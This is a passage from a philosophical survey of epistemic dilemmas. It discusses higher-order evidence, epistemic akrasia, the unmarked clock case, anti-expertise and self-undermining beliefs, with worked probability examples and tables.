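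Miss Marple's testimony is also evidence that the vicar did it, but Worsnip thinks it bears more heavily on what the clues support. Suppose that after hearing her, Mabel should be 90 per cent confident that the clues make the vicar's guilt 85 per cent likely, and 10 per cent confident that they make it only 5 per cent likely. Her confidence in his guilt should then be

(0.9 × 0.85) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.77.

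If belief requires 80 per cent confidence, she should believe that the clues support believing he is guilty, but she shouldn't believe he is guilty.

These figures also show a weakness in the example. Miss Marple was talking about the clues, whereas the coherence requirement concerns Mabel's total evidence, which includes what Miss Marple said. If Mabel can do this calculation, she can see that her total evidence falls short of supporting belief, and she can coherently suspend judgment. The conflict is real only if her total evidence also misleads her about what it supports. Worsnip admits that this is hard to establish for any particular version of the story. He argues only that some version should work, because nothing guarantees that the two claims always reach the threshold for belief together.

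### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson published an example in 2011 that doesn't involve testimony. In a simple version, you glance at a clock that has no marks and only one hand, which jumps from minute to minute. The hand is at 20, but you can read it only to within one minute. For all you know, it is at 19, 20 or 21, with each equally likely. Two of the three are odd, so you should be 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd minute.

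But your evidence depends on where the hand is:

| Position of the hand | Positions you can't rule out | Support for "the minute is odd" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 |

You can't tell which row describes your situation, and in two of the three, your evidence makes it only 1/3 likely that the minute is odd. So it is 2/3 likely that the minute is odd, and also 2/3 likely that your evidence makes this only 1/3 likely. If a confidence of 60 per cent were enough for belief, you should believe that the minute is odd and also believe that your evidence doesn't support believing it. This kind of conflict doesn't depend on a low threshold. Williamson argues that it can be rational to believe something even when your evidence makes it almost certain that believing it is not rational.

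The same conflict arises for degrees of confidence. It seems incoherent to be more confident of a claim than you expect your evidence to warrant. But here your evidence warrants a confidence of 2/3, while you should expect it to warrant only 4/9, the average of the three rows.

This depends on your not knowing exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that you had narrowed the position down to 19, 20 and 21, you could work out that the hand was at 20, because no other position leaves exactly those three open. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, and he thinks people often know something without being able to tell that they know it.

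### Whether doubts about support always reduce it

In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion rejects Worsnip's first premise because she thinks that evidence about what your evidence supports always affects what it supports. If this higher-order evidence is weightier, it defeats the first-order evidence. Sometimes the first-order evidence is weightier and defeats the higher-order evidence. For example, when her four-year-old tells her she is confused about round cubes because he has just seen one at a friend's house, her reasons for thinking that there are no round cubes defeat his testimony.

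But two bodies of evidence can affect each other without ending up in agreement. Miss Marple's testimony greatly changes how confident Mabel should be that the vicar did it, but in the calculation above that confidence still falls short of belief. The clock case is even harder for Simion, because it involves no separate higher-order evidence that could act as a defeater. The glance that shows you roughly where the hand is also leaves you unsure what your evidence supports.

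Worsnip objects that anyone who rejects his first premise must deny that people can have justified false beliefs about what their evidence supports. Simion replies that she only has to deny that people can be justified in falsely believing that their evidence does *not* support a claim. On her view, they can still be justified in falsely believing that it does.

That exception allows Mabel's conflict to arise again, since she falsely believes that her evidence does support the vicar's guilt. Simion could extend her view to suspending judgment, and say that evidence never supports suspending while also supporting the belief that suspending is wrong. But if Mabel thinks her evidence requires her to believe in the vicar's guilt, she thinks it is wrong to suspend judgment. Her false belief would then be unjustified, and Simion would have to accept the broader claim.

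Worsnip also argues that defeat works in only one direction. A doubt can take away your reasons for believing something, and you should then suspend judgment. But Mabel's clues never gave her a reason to believe that the vicar did it, so there is nothing to defeat. She would need enough evidence of his guilt to rationally believe in it, not just a reason to doubt that she should suspend judgment.

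### Mistakes about what rationality requires

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that nobody can rationally have a false belief about what rationality requires. He calls this the fixed-point thesis. It covers only truths that people can know a priori, without relying on observation. So you might rationally be wrong about who committed a murder or which clues you have found, but not about what a given set of clues would make it rational to believe.

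Titelbaum starts from a version of Worsnip's third premise, that no situation permits an attitude together with the belief that this attitude is forbidden. By "permits" he means that some complete set of attitudes includes the one in question and has no rational flaw. A situation requires an attitude if every flawless set includes it. He then argues as follows:

1. Suppose your situation requires a certain attitude but permits you to believe that this attitude is forbidden.
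2. Then some flawless set of attitudes includes the belief that the attitude is forbidden.
3. Every flawless set includes the attitude itself, because your situation requires it.
4. So this flawless set includes both the attitude and the belief that it is forbidden.
5. But a set that includes both is akratic and therefore not flawless, so the supposition is false.

This rules out only mistakes about your own situation. To extend the result, Titelbaum considers what the rules of rationality would have to be like. Suppose one rule permits and requires you to believe whatever people tell you, and someone tells you that rationality forbids believing what people tell you. The rule permits you to believe this. But then you hold a belief that you think rationality forbids. Since that is akratic, the rule can't be correct.

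An exception for testimony that contradicts the rule itself isn't enough. Suppose you can see that you have hands, and someone tells you that either you have no hands or rationality forbids believing testimony. This doesn't contradict the rule, so you may believe it. But together with what you see, it entails that rationality forbids believing testimony, and you are akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that every rule needs an exception for anything that contradicts an a priori truth about rationality. He thinks limiting the exception to truths about your own situation would be ad hoc, because whatever lets you work out what your situation requires should work equally well for other situations.

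The five-step argument is valid, but it doesn't show that there are no dilemmas. Titelbaum defines a rational dilemma as a situation in which no set of attitudes is flawless. If Mabel is in one, her situation permits no set of attitudes, so it doesn't permit her to have a false belief about rationality. A dilemmist can therefore accept the fixed-point thesis. To conclude from this thesis that total evidence never misleads people about what rationality requires, Titelbaum must also assume that people are always permitted to believe what their total evidence supports. Dilemmists deny this, at least if a permitted belief is one that belongs to some flawless set.

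The thesis doesn't apply to the clock example either, which Titelbaum sets aside in a footnote because the person in it can't tell what her evidence is. She may know what each possible body of evidence would support without knowing which one she has.

In *Anti-Exceptionalism about Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*, Field asks why evidence about rationality should behave differently from evidence about anything else. She imagines that you take your first logic course with an instructor who thinks rationality sometimes requires contradictory beliefs. He teaches you the best arguments for this view and some unconvincing objections to it. You can't refute the arguments, and by the end of the course you agree with him. Field thinks the natural explanation is that your evidence supports a false belief about what rationality requires.

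Titelbaum's preferred explanation is that everyone can justify the truth about rationality by reflection, and that nothing they learn from experience can outweigh this justification. Field replies that this explanation depends on three contentious claims: that everyone has this justification, that nothing can defeat it, and that it is strong enough to settle what they should believe. A beginner may start with some reason to avoid contradictions, but it isn't clear why she should still have that reason after a whole course of arguments she can't answer.

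If all a priori truths had this protection, people would also have conclusive justification for the right answers to the hardest questions in philosophy, which Worsnip calls a "wild" idea. If only truths about rationality have it, Titelbaum has to explain why they are special. He can say that the rules would otherwise lead people into akrasia, but this assumes that akrasia is always irrational, which Field denies.

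Darren Bradley offers another way to avoid the mismatch. He holds that evidence about what rationality requires can change what it requires. Field objects that this would require the logic student to believe a contradiction, so the ban on contradictory beliefs would not apply to everyone.

### Smithies on evidential support

Smithies agrees with Titelbaum that evidence can't mislead people about rationality, and *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* adds that it can't mislead them about what their evidence is either. The paper starts from the premise that evidence never supports both a claim and its negation, so anyone who follows the evidence is coherent in this respect without having to obey a separate requirement. Smithies thinks a similar constraint rules out akrasia. If your evidence makes rain 70 per cent likely, it also makes it certain that your evidence makes rain 70 per cent likely.

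He derives this constraint from two assumptions. One is that truths about what a body of evidence supports are necessary and, like truths of logic, certain whatever evidence you have. The other is that your evidence consists of facts about how things currently seem to you. A demon could deceive you about whether there is a clock in front of you, and could even make you believe something false about how things seem. But Smithies thinks it couldn't give you evidence for that false belief, because your evidence about how things seem is just how they seem.

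If Smithies is right, Worsnip's first premise is false in every case. Your evidence in the clock example is how the clock looks, not what you know about the hand. Your evidence makes it certain that you have that evidence and that it supports "odd" to a particular degree, so the three rows of the table don't represent three possibilities that your evidence leaves open. Smithies also accepts the strange result that when Miss Marple tells Mabel that the clues show the vicar's guilt, Mabel's evidence makes it certain that Miss Marple is wrong.

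Smithies uses his distinction between ideal and non-ideal rationality to explain why this sounds implausible. An ideal reasoner would be certain that Miss Marple was wrong, but someone with Mabel's limitations may do better to trust her. The non-ideal standards might still conflict, however. If they require Mabel to trust Miss Marple about what the evidence supports, to suspend judgment about the vicar and not to be akratic, she has the same problem as before. To avoid it, Smithies has to say which of these requirements Mabel may ignore.

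Smithies also has to explain why coherence matters when people aren't following their evidence. In his example, three detectives have evidence that is neutral between murder and suicide. Amy suspends judgment, Beth believes it was murder, and Carl believes both that it was murder and that it was suicide, though he knows it can't have been both. Beth seems to be doing better than Carl, even though neither follows the evidence. Smithies says this is because Beth would get an easier case right and Carl wouldn't. If Beth's beliefs were coherent only by luck, he thinks they would be no better than Carl's. That is plausible, and it makes it less tempting to think coherence is valuable in itself.

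### Cases in which akrasia seems harmless

The direct way to keep Worsnip's first two premises without accepting dilemmas is to reject the third. Field defends a view she calls Incoherentism, on which rationality sometimes requires incoherence and makes no conflicting demand. On this view, Mabel should suspend judgment about whether the vicar is guilty while believing that her evidence shows he is, and she does nothing wrong in doing so.

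In *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (2021), Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio describe several families of cases in which akratic people seem reasonable. In some of them, people are wrong about which beliefs they have. Suppose you are 79 per cent confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and you know that you should be exactly that confident. You reasonably think that 75 per cent confidence is enough for belief, but the true threshold is 80 per cent. So you think you ought to believe that the Yankees will get there, but you don't believe it. In another case, Plato's *Republic* convinces you that knowledge excludes belief. You know that your spouse is a good person and conclude that you shouldn't believe it. But knowing it involves believing it, so you believe something you think you shouldn't.

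Other cases involve false theories of rationality. Suppose Williamson has convinced you that you shouldn't believe anything you don't know. You don't know that your lottery ticket will lose, so you think you shouldn't believe it will, but you believe it anyway. Hawthorne and colleagues find it implausible that you are being irrational if Williamson is wrong and you should believe it. They say the same about someone whom the philosopher Peter Unger has persuaded that nobody knows anything and that therefore none of our beliefs are rational. She can hardly be expected to give up all her beliefs.

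The Yankees and Plato examples show that the coherence requirement needs an exception for people who are mistaken about their own attitudes. Titelbaum already sets such people aside, and the exception doesn't apply to Mabel, who knows that she is suspending judgment. The examples about theories of rationality are more relevant to her, but also more contentious. Titelbaum would deny that it can be rational to believe a false theory of rationality, and a dilemmist could say that Unger's follower is in a dilemma.

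The best-known argument for the coherence requirement is that it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but it's irrational for me to believe that." Hawthorne and colleagues reply that something can be odd to say but rational to believe. You might rationally believe that your boss is dishonest and that you would never say so, but saying both aloud would be strange. This weakens the argument, though thinking "I shouldn't believe this" about your own belief seems uncomfortable even if you never say it.

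### Reasoning and acting on akratic beliefs

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, defends the idea that believing what our evidence supports is our best bet for knowing what the world is like. She argues that akratic thinkers would reason and act badly. In her main example, Sam, a detective, works through the night and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner reminds him that his late-night reasoning is usually sloppy, so his evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy.

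If akrasia is rational here, Sam should remain confident that Lucy is guilty while becoming confident that his evidence doesn't show it. Horowitz points out that someone who believes a claim but thinks her evidence counts against it could conclude that the evidence is misleading and that she was lucky to find the truth despite it. But if Sam has no other evidence, it is hard to see how he could be at all confident in this conclusion. If he were akratic, he would also be willing to arrest Lucy while betting that his file contained no good case against her.

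The same reasoning is not absurd in the clock example. Each odd minute has even minutes on either side, and vice versa. So wherever the hand is, your evidence favours the wrong answer about whether the minute is odd, and you can know this before you look. If you then think "It's probably odd, and if so, my evidence favours even", you are right about how the example works. You can't use this knowledge to correct yourself, because you can't tell which answer your evidence favours.

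Horowitz accepts such exceptions, and comparing the clock example with Sam's case helps to explain them. Evidence about thefts usually points to the thief, so if Sam learns that his evidence doesn't point to Lucy, he has a reason to doubt that she is guilty. In the clock example, learning that your evidence gave little support to "odd" would show that the minute was odd. Akrasia therefore looks irrational when people can expect their evidence to point to the truth, but not when they can expect it to point away from it.

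The clock also raises a doubt about the requirement to follow the evidence. On the squared measure of inaccuracy used for the pilot, someone who follows the evidence about the clock always scores 4/9, or about 0.44, while someone who stays at 50 per cent always scores 0.25, which is better. Yet once you have looked, your evidence leaves open two odd positions and one even one, so a confidence of 2/3 that the minute is odd has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.22, which is better than 0.25. An anti-dilemmist could say that you should ignore the clock when you consider whether the minute is odd, but this means giving up evidentialism.

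### Letting coherence win

Worsnip once thought that nothing could settle which requirement someone in Mabel's position should satisfy. He now thinks that coherence takes priority, because Mabel has an excuse for not following her evidence but none for being incoherent. She can't know that her evidence fails to support the vicar's guilt, because that same evidence supports believing that it does. But she can always know that it would be incoherent to think she ought to believe something while not believing it. Worsnip adds that she couldn't suspend judgment for the right reasons while thinking that her evidence forbids it.

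His second point implies that Mabel should make herself coherent by believing that the vicar did it, on the basis of clues that point to nobody and testimony that doesn't justify the belief. That is hard to accept. His point also removes the dilemma only in Worsnip's strict sense, in which neither requirement has priority. If Mabel needs an excuse for not following her evidence, she has still broken a requirement. As an alternative, Worsnip considers the principle that requirements don't apply to people who couldn't know about them. This would remove the conflict, but rationality would no longer always require people to follow their evidence, and he is sceptical of the principle anyway.

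Worsnip mentions another possibility that is more useful to anti-dilemmists, which is that evidence short of certainty might permit belief without requiring it. Mabel could then suspend judgment both about the vicar and about what her evidence supports, and she would be coherent without ignoring her evidence. This suits Worsnip's larger aim of showing that structural requirements don't reduce to substantive ones. If her evidence permits each attitude but coherence forbids the combination, there are two kinds of requirement even though she can satisfy both. But this possibility doesn't help with degrees of confidence in the clock example, where the evidence seems to leave no such choice.

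### Whether one answer covers every case

Of the answers discussed here, only Smithies's account and the rejection of the coherence requirement apply to all four cases (the pilot, Mabel, the logic student and the clock). If Smithies is right, the person's evidence in each case makes it certain what that evidence supports. This is a lot to accept in order to avoid dilemmas, especially for anyone who thinks evidence includes what people know about the world.

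Rejecting the coherence requirement is simpler, but on its own it implies that Sam can rationally be sure of Lucy's guilt while thinking that he has no good evidence for it. It also does not resolve conflicts that arise without akrasia, such as the one between the laws of probability and an expert's testimony against a logical truth.

Anti-dilemmists can treat the cases differently. They could say that the partner's warning reduces the support for Sam's conclusion, that Mabel may suspend judgment about what her evidence supports, and that you may be akratic about the clock. These answers are compatible if coherence usually results from following the evidence but is not itself a requirement. But anyone who gives all three still has to explain how a warning about Sam's reasoning can weaken the support for a conclusion that his clues establish.

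## Beliefs that undermine their own truth or evidence

Sam's conclusions about the jewel theft don't change the clues in his file, but in other cases forming a belief changes a person's evidence, or even the fact the belief is about. This is a problem for the evidentialist argument against dilemmas, because an attitude that fits the evidence now may stop fitting as soon as someone adopts it.

### Evidence that disappears

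Foley described in 1991 a kind of case in which adopting a belief would destroy the person's evidence for it. Suppose a historian has read old letters that show a treaty is a forgery. If she comes to believe this, a fire will destroy the letters and a drug will erase her memory of them. The treaty is a forgery whatever she believes, but she can't believe it is one and still have evidence for it.

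If she forms the belief, she loses her evidence, and she can then suspend judgment, which fits the evidence she has left. She has lost something valuable, but she still has a permissible attitude. The conflict would last only if the letters and her memory came back whenever she gave up the belief, so that she had the evidence exactly when she didn't believe. Even then, it isn't clear that she would be wrong to hold the belief. People forget how they learned most of what they know, and it would be odd to tell them to stop believing it.

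An anti-dilemmist might add that the historian can foresee losing the letters in the fire, and so has no reason to form the belief that the treaty is a forgery. This is unconvincing, because the letters show that it is a forgery, and knowing that she will lose them doesn't make that any less likely.

### The runner

Foresight matters more for Odegard's runner, who will become overconfident and lose if he believes he will win. Conee answers that the runner should suspend judgment.

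The runner's training times show that he will win if he stays wary of his rivals, but not that he will win whatever he believes. Once he foresees that believing he will win would make him less wary, he can't treat his times as a reason to believe it. But if he suspends judgment and notices that he has, he knows that he is still wary. His times then support the claim that he will win, and he seems to have no excuse for not believing it.

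Real races are uncertain enough that he can avoid the dilemma. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of winning if he doesn't believe that he will win, and that belief requires 95 per cent confidence. He can then have the 90 per cent confidence his evidence supports without believing that he will win. The case is a dilemma only if his chance of winning without the belief is at least as high as the confidence that belief requires.

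Wagner associates Conee's reply with the idea that a neutral stance is the most rational option, even if it isn't perfect. An anti-dilemmist needs a stronger claim, because if suspending judgment is only the least irrational option, the runner is in a dilemma by Christensen's standards, though not by Simion's.

### Anti-experts

Philosophers make the problem harder by removing the element of chance. *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, by Raleigh, discusses an example that goes back to a 1982 paper by Conee. A neurologist has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state, S, if and only if they are not. She is confident that it works. Then someone puts it on her head and switches it on. She is now what philosophers call an anti-expert about the claim that her brain is in state S.

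| Her attitude to "my brain is in state S" | Whether it is | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | No | She believes something false |
| Disbelief | Yes | She disbelieves something true |
| Suspension | Yes | She makes no mistake, but can work out that the claim is true |

Suspending looks like the obvious choice, and for a milder kind of anti-expert it would be. A friend who is wrong whenever he has an opinion about a horse race can avoid error by having no opinion, and nothing then follows about which horse will win. The neurologist's device is different because it also settles what happens if she has no opinion. She can reason as follows:

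1. I don't believe that my brain is in state S.
2. If I don't believe that my brain is in state S, then it is.
3. So my brain is in state S.

If she accepts the conclusion, the device makes it false. Conee thought that she may accept both premises, decline to draw the conclusion, and keep suspending judgment. Reed Richter took a similar view in 1990.

Roy Sorensen raised two objections to this in 1987. The first is that it sets the standard of rationality too low. Caution must become irrational at some point, and it is hard to imagine clearer support for a claim than an argument this simple from premises she accepts. The second is that a fully attentive and rational person who grasped the premises would automatically believe the conclusion, so suspending judgment wouldn't be a stable option for her.

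Conee's advice is easier to defend given the usual reason for believing what our evidence supports, which is that we will then probably be right. The neurologist knows that she would be wrong if she believed the conclusion. Under the scoring used for the preface paradox, she would lose 9 points by either believing or disbelieving it and score 0 by suspending judgment, so suspending judgment is her best option.

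A proposal by Eder in *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas* would support this verdict. She considers ideal thinkers who have evidence for a claim of the form "p, and nobody believes that p", such as "there is a beetle under the floor, and nobody believes there is". If a thinker comes to believe the whole claim, its second half becomes false. As Hughes reports, Eder holds that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's evidence stably supports it. If support must survive adopting the belief to count as stable, the neurologist's evidence stably supports neither belief nor disbelief, and she may suspend judgment.

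This is a reasonable amendment to evidentialism, but it has a drawback. Feldman and Conee's original principle is about the evidence a person has at the time, and when the neurologist suspends judgment, her evidence entails that her brain is in state S. An evidentialist who adopts the amendment has to say that she may look at a proof, find no fault in it and still not believe its conclusion. She could also avoid the dilemma by not thinking about her brain at all, since evidentialism only requires that any attitude she has fit her evidence. That may be difficult with the device humming on her head.

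### Degrees of confidence

Being only partly confident doesn't avoid the neurologist's problem in general, and a version of the problem for credences shows why. Suppose a machine measures your credence that a lamp will light at noon, and lights the lamp if and only if that credence is below 0.5. You know how the machine works and what your credence is.

| Your credence that the lamp will light | What the lamp does | Credence your evidence then supports | Squared error |
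| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Lights | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Lights | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | Lights | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | Stays dark | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Stays dark | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Stays dark | 0 | 1 |

Any credence below 0.5 that the lamp will light guarantees that it will, and any other credence guarantees that it won't. So no credence matches the evidence you would have if you adopted it. But a credence of exactly 0.5 is the most accurate, because it has the smallest squared error, 0.25.

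Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, describes the appeal of the view that which credences are rational depends on how close credences come to the truth. In the lamp case, this view suggests that you should settle on a credence of 0.5. But if you do, and you know that you have, you know that the lamp will stay dark. You are then 50 per cent confident of something you know won't happen, which also violates the laws of probability.

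People with ordinary introspection can escape the puzzle, because few of us could tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.49. If your credence were 0.5 but you thought it equally likely to be 0.5 or slightly lower, you should be exactly 50 per cent confident that the lamp will light, and your credence would fit your evidence. The puzzle therefore requires someone who knows her own credence exactly. We can give her this knowledge by adding a screen that displays the machine's measurement, provided that the lamp still responds to any change of mind up to noon.

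### Refusing to accept that one is an anti-expert

Sorensen's own solution is to deny that any amount of observation could make it rational for the neurologist to believe that the device works on her. He argued that if she believed it, she would either keep changing her mind or have to ignore a simple valid argument. It would always be more rational for her to think that the trials had misled her. She can rationally become somewhat more confident that she is an anti-expert, and believe that she might be one, but she cannot rationally believe outright that she is.

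Sorensen compared this to claims such as "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which he called blindspots. Such a claim can be true, but nobody can correctly believe it about themselves. Suppose you see rain, but a brain scanner with an excellent record indicates that you don't believe it is raining. According to Sorensen, you should conclude that the scanner is faulty or that you are hallucinating the rain.

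Raleigh notes that Richard Jeffrey gave similar advice about action. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man will die if he is in the city where Death plans to meet him tomorrow, and Death chooses the city by predicting very reliably where the man will be. If the man decides to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be there and would rather be in Damascus, but if he decides to stay in Damascus, he would rather be in Aleppo for the same reason. Jeffrey thought that someone who seems to face such a choice should reassess his beliefs and desires before making it. The man has only two options, but a believer can also suspend judgment.

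Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, explain why news of this sort is unusual. They distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, or bad at tracking the truth, from learning that it is anti-reliable, or tends to get things wrong. If you learn that your sense of direction is no better than chance, you can stop relying on it, and if you learn that your first guess is usually wrong, you can go the other way. But suppose you learn that the direction you settle on after taking everything into account, including this news, is usually wrong. Reversing your opinion won't help, because the reversed opinion would then be the one you had settled on.

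The impaired reasoners discussed earlier don't have this problem. When Christensen hears that his coffee was drugged, he can become less confident in his answer, and nothing in the story makes his reduced confidence wrong too.

Egan and Elga also prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably take oneself to be. A simple calculation illustrates why there is a limit. Suppose your credences obey the laws of probability and you know that your credence in a claim is c. The squared error you expect is then

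c × (1 − c)² + (1 − c) × c² = c(1 − c),

which is never more than 0.25. If you are 90 per cent confident, for example, you expect an error of 0.09, although you will score 0.81 if you turn out to be wrong. You can't coherently be confident of something and also expect to be badly mistaken about it.

In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) takes Egan and Elga to conclude that it is never rational to believe oneself to be an anti-expert. He denies this for agents like us, and describes cases in which this belief makes a real person more rational. This could happen to an investor who accepts that the shares she believes in usually fall. She could sensibly let someone else choose her shares, even if she can't help believing in her favourites.

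The calculation shows that someone who knows her own opinions can't coherently combine them with the belief that she is an anti-expert. But on the wide-scope reading of coherence, it leaves open which of these she should give up. The neurologist has watched the device work on many people. A colleague standing next to her, who has watched the same trials, should believe that it is working on her too. If the neurologist refuses to believe this, she seems to be making an exception for herself that her evidence doesn't support.

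Sorensen could reply that blindspots already work like this, since the colleague can believe "It's raining and she doesn't believe that it is", while the neurologist can't. But in ordinary blindspot cases, she can look out of the window, believe that it is raining and correctly conclude that the second half of the claim is no longer true. Her evidence about the device, by contrast, doesn't become weaker when she thinks about it.

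### A version without observations

Raleigh constructs an example with no observation to distrust. The example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this total mental state" refers to everything in your mind at the time, including that thought. If you believe it, you are bound to be wrong, like someone who points to the top of her own head and claims not to be that tall.

Now suppose that Selma is only considering whether to form this belief. If she did, she would be in a state made up of everything now in her mind plus the new belief, and the belief would be that she isn't in that state. The claim is true now, because she hasn't formed the belief and so isn't in the state, but it would be false if she formed the belief. She can work this out by reflection. To deny it, she would have to reject a valid deduction, which is what Sorensen criticised Conee for permitting.

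Raleigh acknowledges that Selma can believe this particular claim truly if something else in her mind changes first, perhaps because she notices a bird singing. Forming the belief then no longer puts her in the state it is about. But he answers that the same instability will arise for a new claim about her new state. He compares this to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which adding an unprovable truth to a system of arithmetic as an axiom leaves a different truth that the enlarged system can't prove.

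He is right that Selma can never catch up, but an anti-dilemmist can say that she is permitted to be one truth behind. Nelson's example of the oak trees suggests that nobody has to believe everything they could work out, and Selma could come to believe each missed truth a moment later.

### "I do not believe that this sentence is true"

Another version uses the self-referential sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true." If you believe it, it is false, and you can see that it is false. If you don't believe it, it is true.

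Conee's solution doesn't seem to work here. The neurologist could notice that she was suspending judgment and decline to infer that her brain was in state S. But if you notice that you don't believe the sentence to be true, you already believe what it expresses, so there is no inference to decline. To suspend judgment, you would have to avoid noticing that you were doing so. Sorensen's solution doesn't work either, because you can tell from the meaning of the sentence that you are an anti-expert about it. According to Hughes, Leonard argues that some ways of presenting the puzzle block both solutions.

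Raleigh mentions a different doubt about this sentence, that it may not express a claim at all. It resembles "This sentence is false", the source of the liar paradox. If neither sentence expresses a claim, you have nothing to believe or disbelieve, so there is no dilemma. But then you clearly don't believe that the sentence is true, which makes it tempting to say that the sentence is right after all.

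Caie (2012) answers that it is indeterminate whether you believe the sentence. A patch of paint can be on the border between red and orange, so that it is indeterminate whether it is red. Similarly, your state of mind could be on the border between believing and not believing. Since the sentence is true exactly when you don't believe it, it would then be indeterminate whether the sentence is true. Your attitude would match the sentence as well as any attitude could, and you wouldn't clearly be making a mistake.

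One worry is that the problem returns with a slightly different sentence, such as "I do not determinately believe that this sentence is true." If your belief in it is indeterminate, you don't determinately believe it, so the sentence is true and you can see that it is. Caie would need a further kind of indeterminacy for this sentence, and then another for the next such sentence. His answer also doesn't help the neurologist. Her brain is presumably either in state S or not, and if the device works perfectly, whether she believes it is in state S is just as determinate.

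### Indeterminate requirements

Leonard thinks instead that it is indeterminate what you *should* believe. On this view, the word "rational" is imprecise in the way "red" is. On some acceptable ways of making it precise, you ought to believe the sentence, and on others you ought not to. Each of them permits some attitude, so you are not in a dilemma, but no attitude is permitted on all of them.

Leonard applies the same idea to evidence of one's own unreliability. On some ways of making "rational" precise, the pilot who sees the hypoxia warning should keep her conclusion, and on other ways she should suspend judgment. Neither option is determinately permissible, so she can't choose freely between them, whereas Knoks's account lets Holmes choose freely between the ideals he can't satisfy together. Leonard also wrote a chapter on normative indeterminacy with Fabrizio Cariani for Routledge's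 2021 collection.

In a handout criticising Leonard's view, Climenhaga reports that Leonard defends it by saying that we know of no principled reason to favour either of two rules: obey the laws of probability, or match your confidence to your expected reliability. But our not knowing of a reason doesn't show that there is none.

Climenhaga suggests a way to follow both rules. Suppose Anna, the logic student with the tautology, learns that she currently solves such problems only 20 per cent of the time. Climenhaga proposes that she doesn't fully understand the sentence, so she should have no credence in what it expresses, but a credence of 0.2 that it expresses a truth. The claim that the sentence expresses a truth isn't itself a tautology, so the laws of probability allow her to be unsure of it. If the sentence were as simple as "If Lenny is happy, then Lenny is happy", she should stay certain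 of it whatever anyone told her about her reliability.

This may be right for a formula too complicated to understand, but it doesn't apply to the pilot, who fully understands the claim that 750 is more than 700.

Leonard's view has a different weakness when applied to self-undermining beliefs. Imprecision in "rational" could explain why it is unclear which of two competing norms to follow. But as Hughes points out, reflexive cases like the anti-expert's don't involve two norms that we could give different statuses. The neurologist's only norm is to believe what her evidence supports. Any standard that permits her to believe that her brain is in state S has to let her ignore the fact that she believes it, and any standard that permits her to suspend has to let her ignore an obvious consequence of suspending. A dilemmist will say that both are faults, even if it is indeterminate which one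 counts.

### Sets of probabilities

Campbell Moore (2018), in *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, considers situations in which any belief you adopt makes you want to change your mind. She suggests that you should then adopt imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single credence.

The lamp example shows how this could help. Suppose your opinion consists of two probabilities, 0 and 1. If your credence were 0, the lamp would light, and your evidence would support 1. If it were 1, the lamp would stay dark, and your evidence would support 0. Having either probability as your credence would therefore give you evidence for the other, so the set as a whole gives you no reason to replace it.

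*Indeterminate Truth and Credences* develops this approach using theories that allow truth to be indeterminate. These theories can give a stable interpretation even to a language that contains the liar sentence. Applying the same method to rational credences yields indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves, at least in some cases that philosophers have presented as challenges for rationality.

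For the lamp, this requires that it be indeterminate whether the lamp lights. Otherwise, you could work out what the lamp will do when your opinion is a set of probabilities, and you should be certain of that. Suppose the machine lights the lamp unless you have a precise credence of 0.5 or more that it will light. If you have a set of probabilities, the lamp will light, so your evidence supports a credence of 1. But if you adopt that credence, the lamp stays dark. Imprecise probabilities therefore seem better suited to claims about one's own state of mind than to claims about lamps and brains.

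### The case for a real dilemma

Hughes reports that Thomas Brouwer and Graham Priest both argue that reflexive cases are genuine dilemmas, in which people are bound to be irrational whatever their attitude. In Christensen's version of Brouwer's example, R is the claim "I reject R". If you reject R, it is true, so you have rejected a truth. If you accept R, suspend judgment or have no view, it is false, and you can see that you ought to reject it. The example is meant to challenge a natural response to paradoxical sentences, which is to reject them without accepting their negations.

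In a definition that Wagner quotes, Brouwer allows that someone with no opinion about such a claim might avoid an unacceptable set of attitudes, but only by "being cognitively imperfect in some other manner". An anti-dilemmist can accept this but deny that every imperfection breaks a requirement, since having no view about R is hardly a serious fault.

Priest's 2002 paper on rational dilemmas discusses Newcomb's paradox. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets you an extra thousand whatever she predicted. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Even if Priest is right that rationality requires each choice, the conflict is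 about what to do, so it makes epistemic dilemmas less surprising but doesn't show that there are any.

The self-referential sentences are the hardest to escape by suspending judgment or doubting one's evidence, but they depend on contested views about which sentences express claims. The lamp with a screen seems to me a stronger case.
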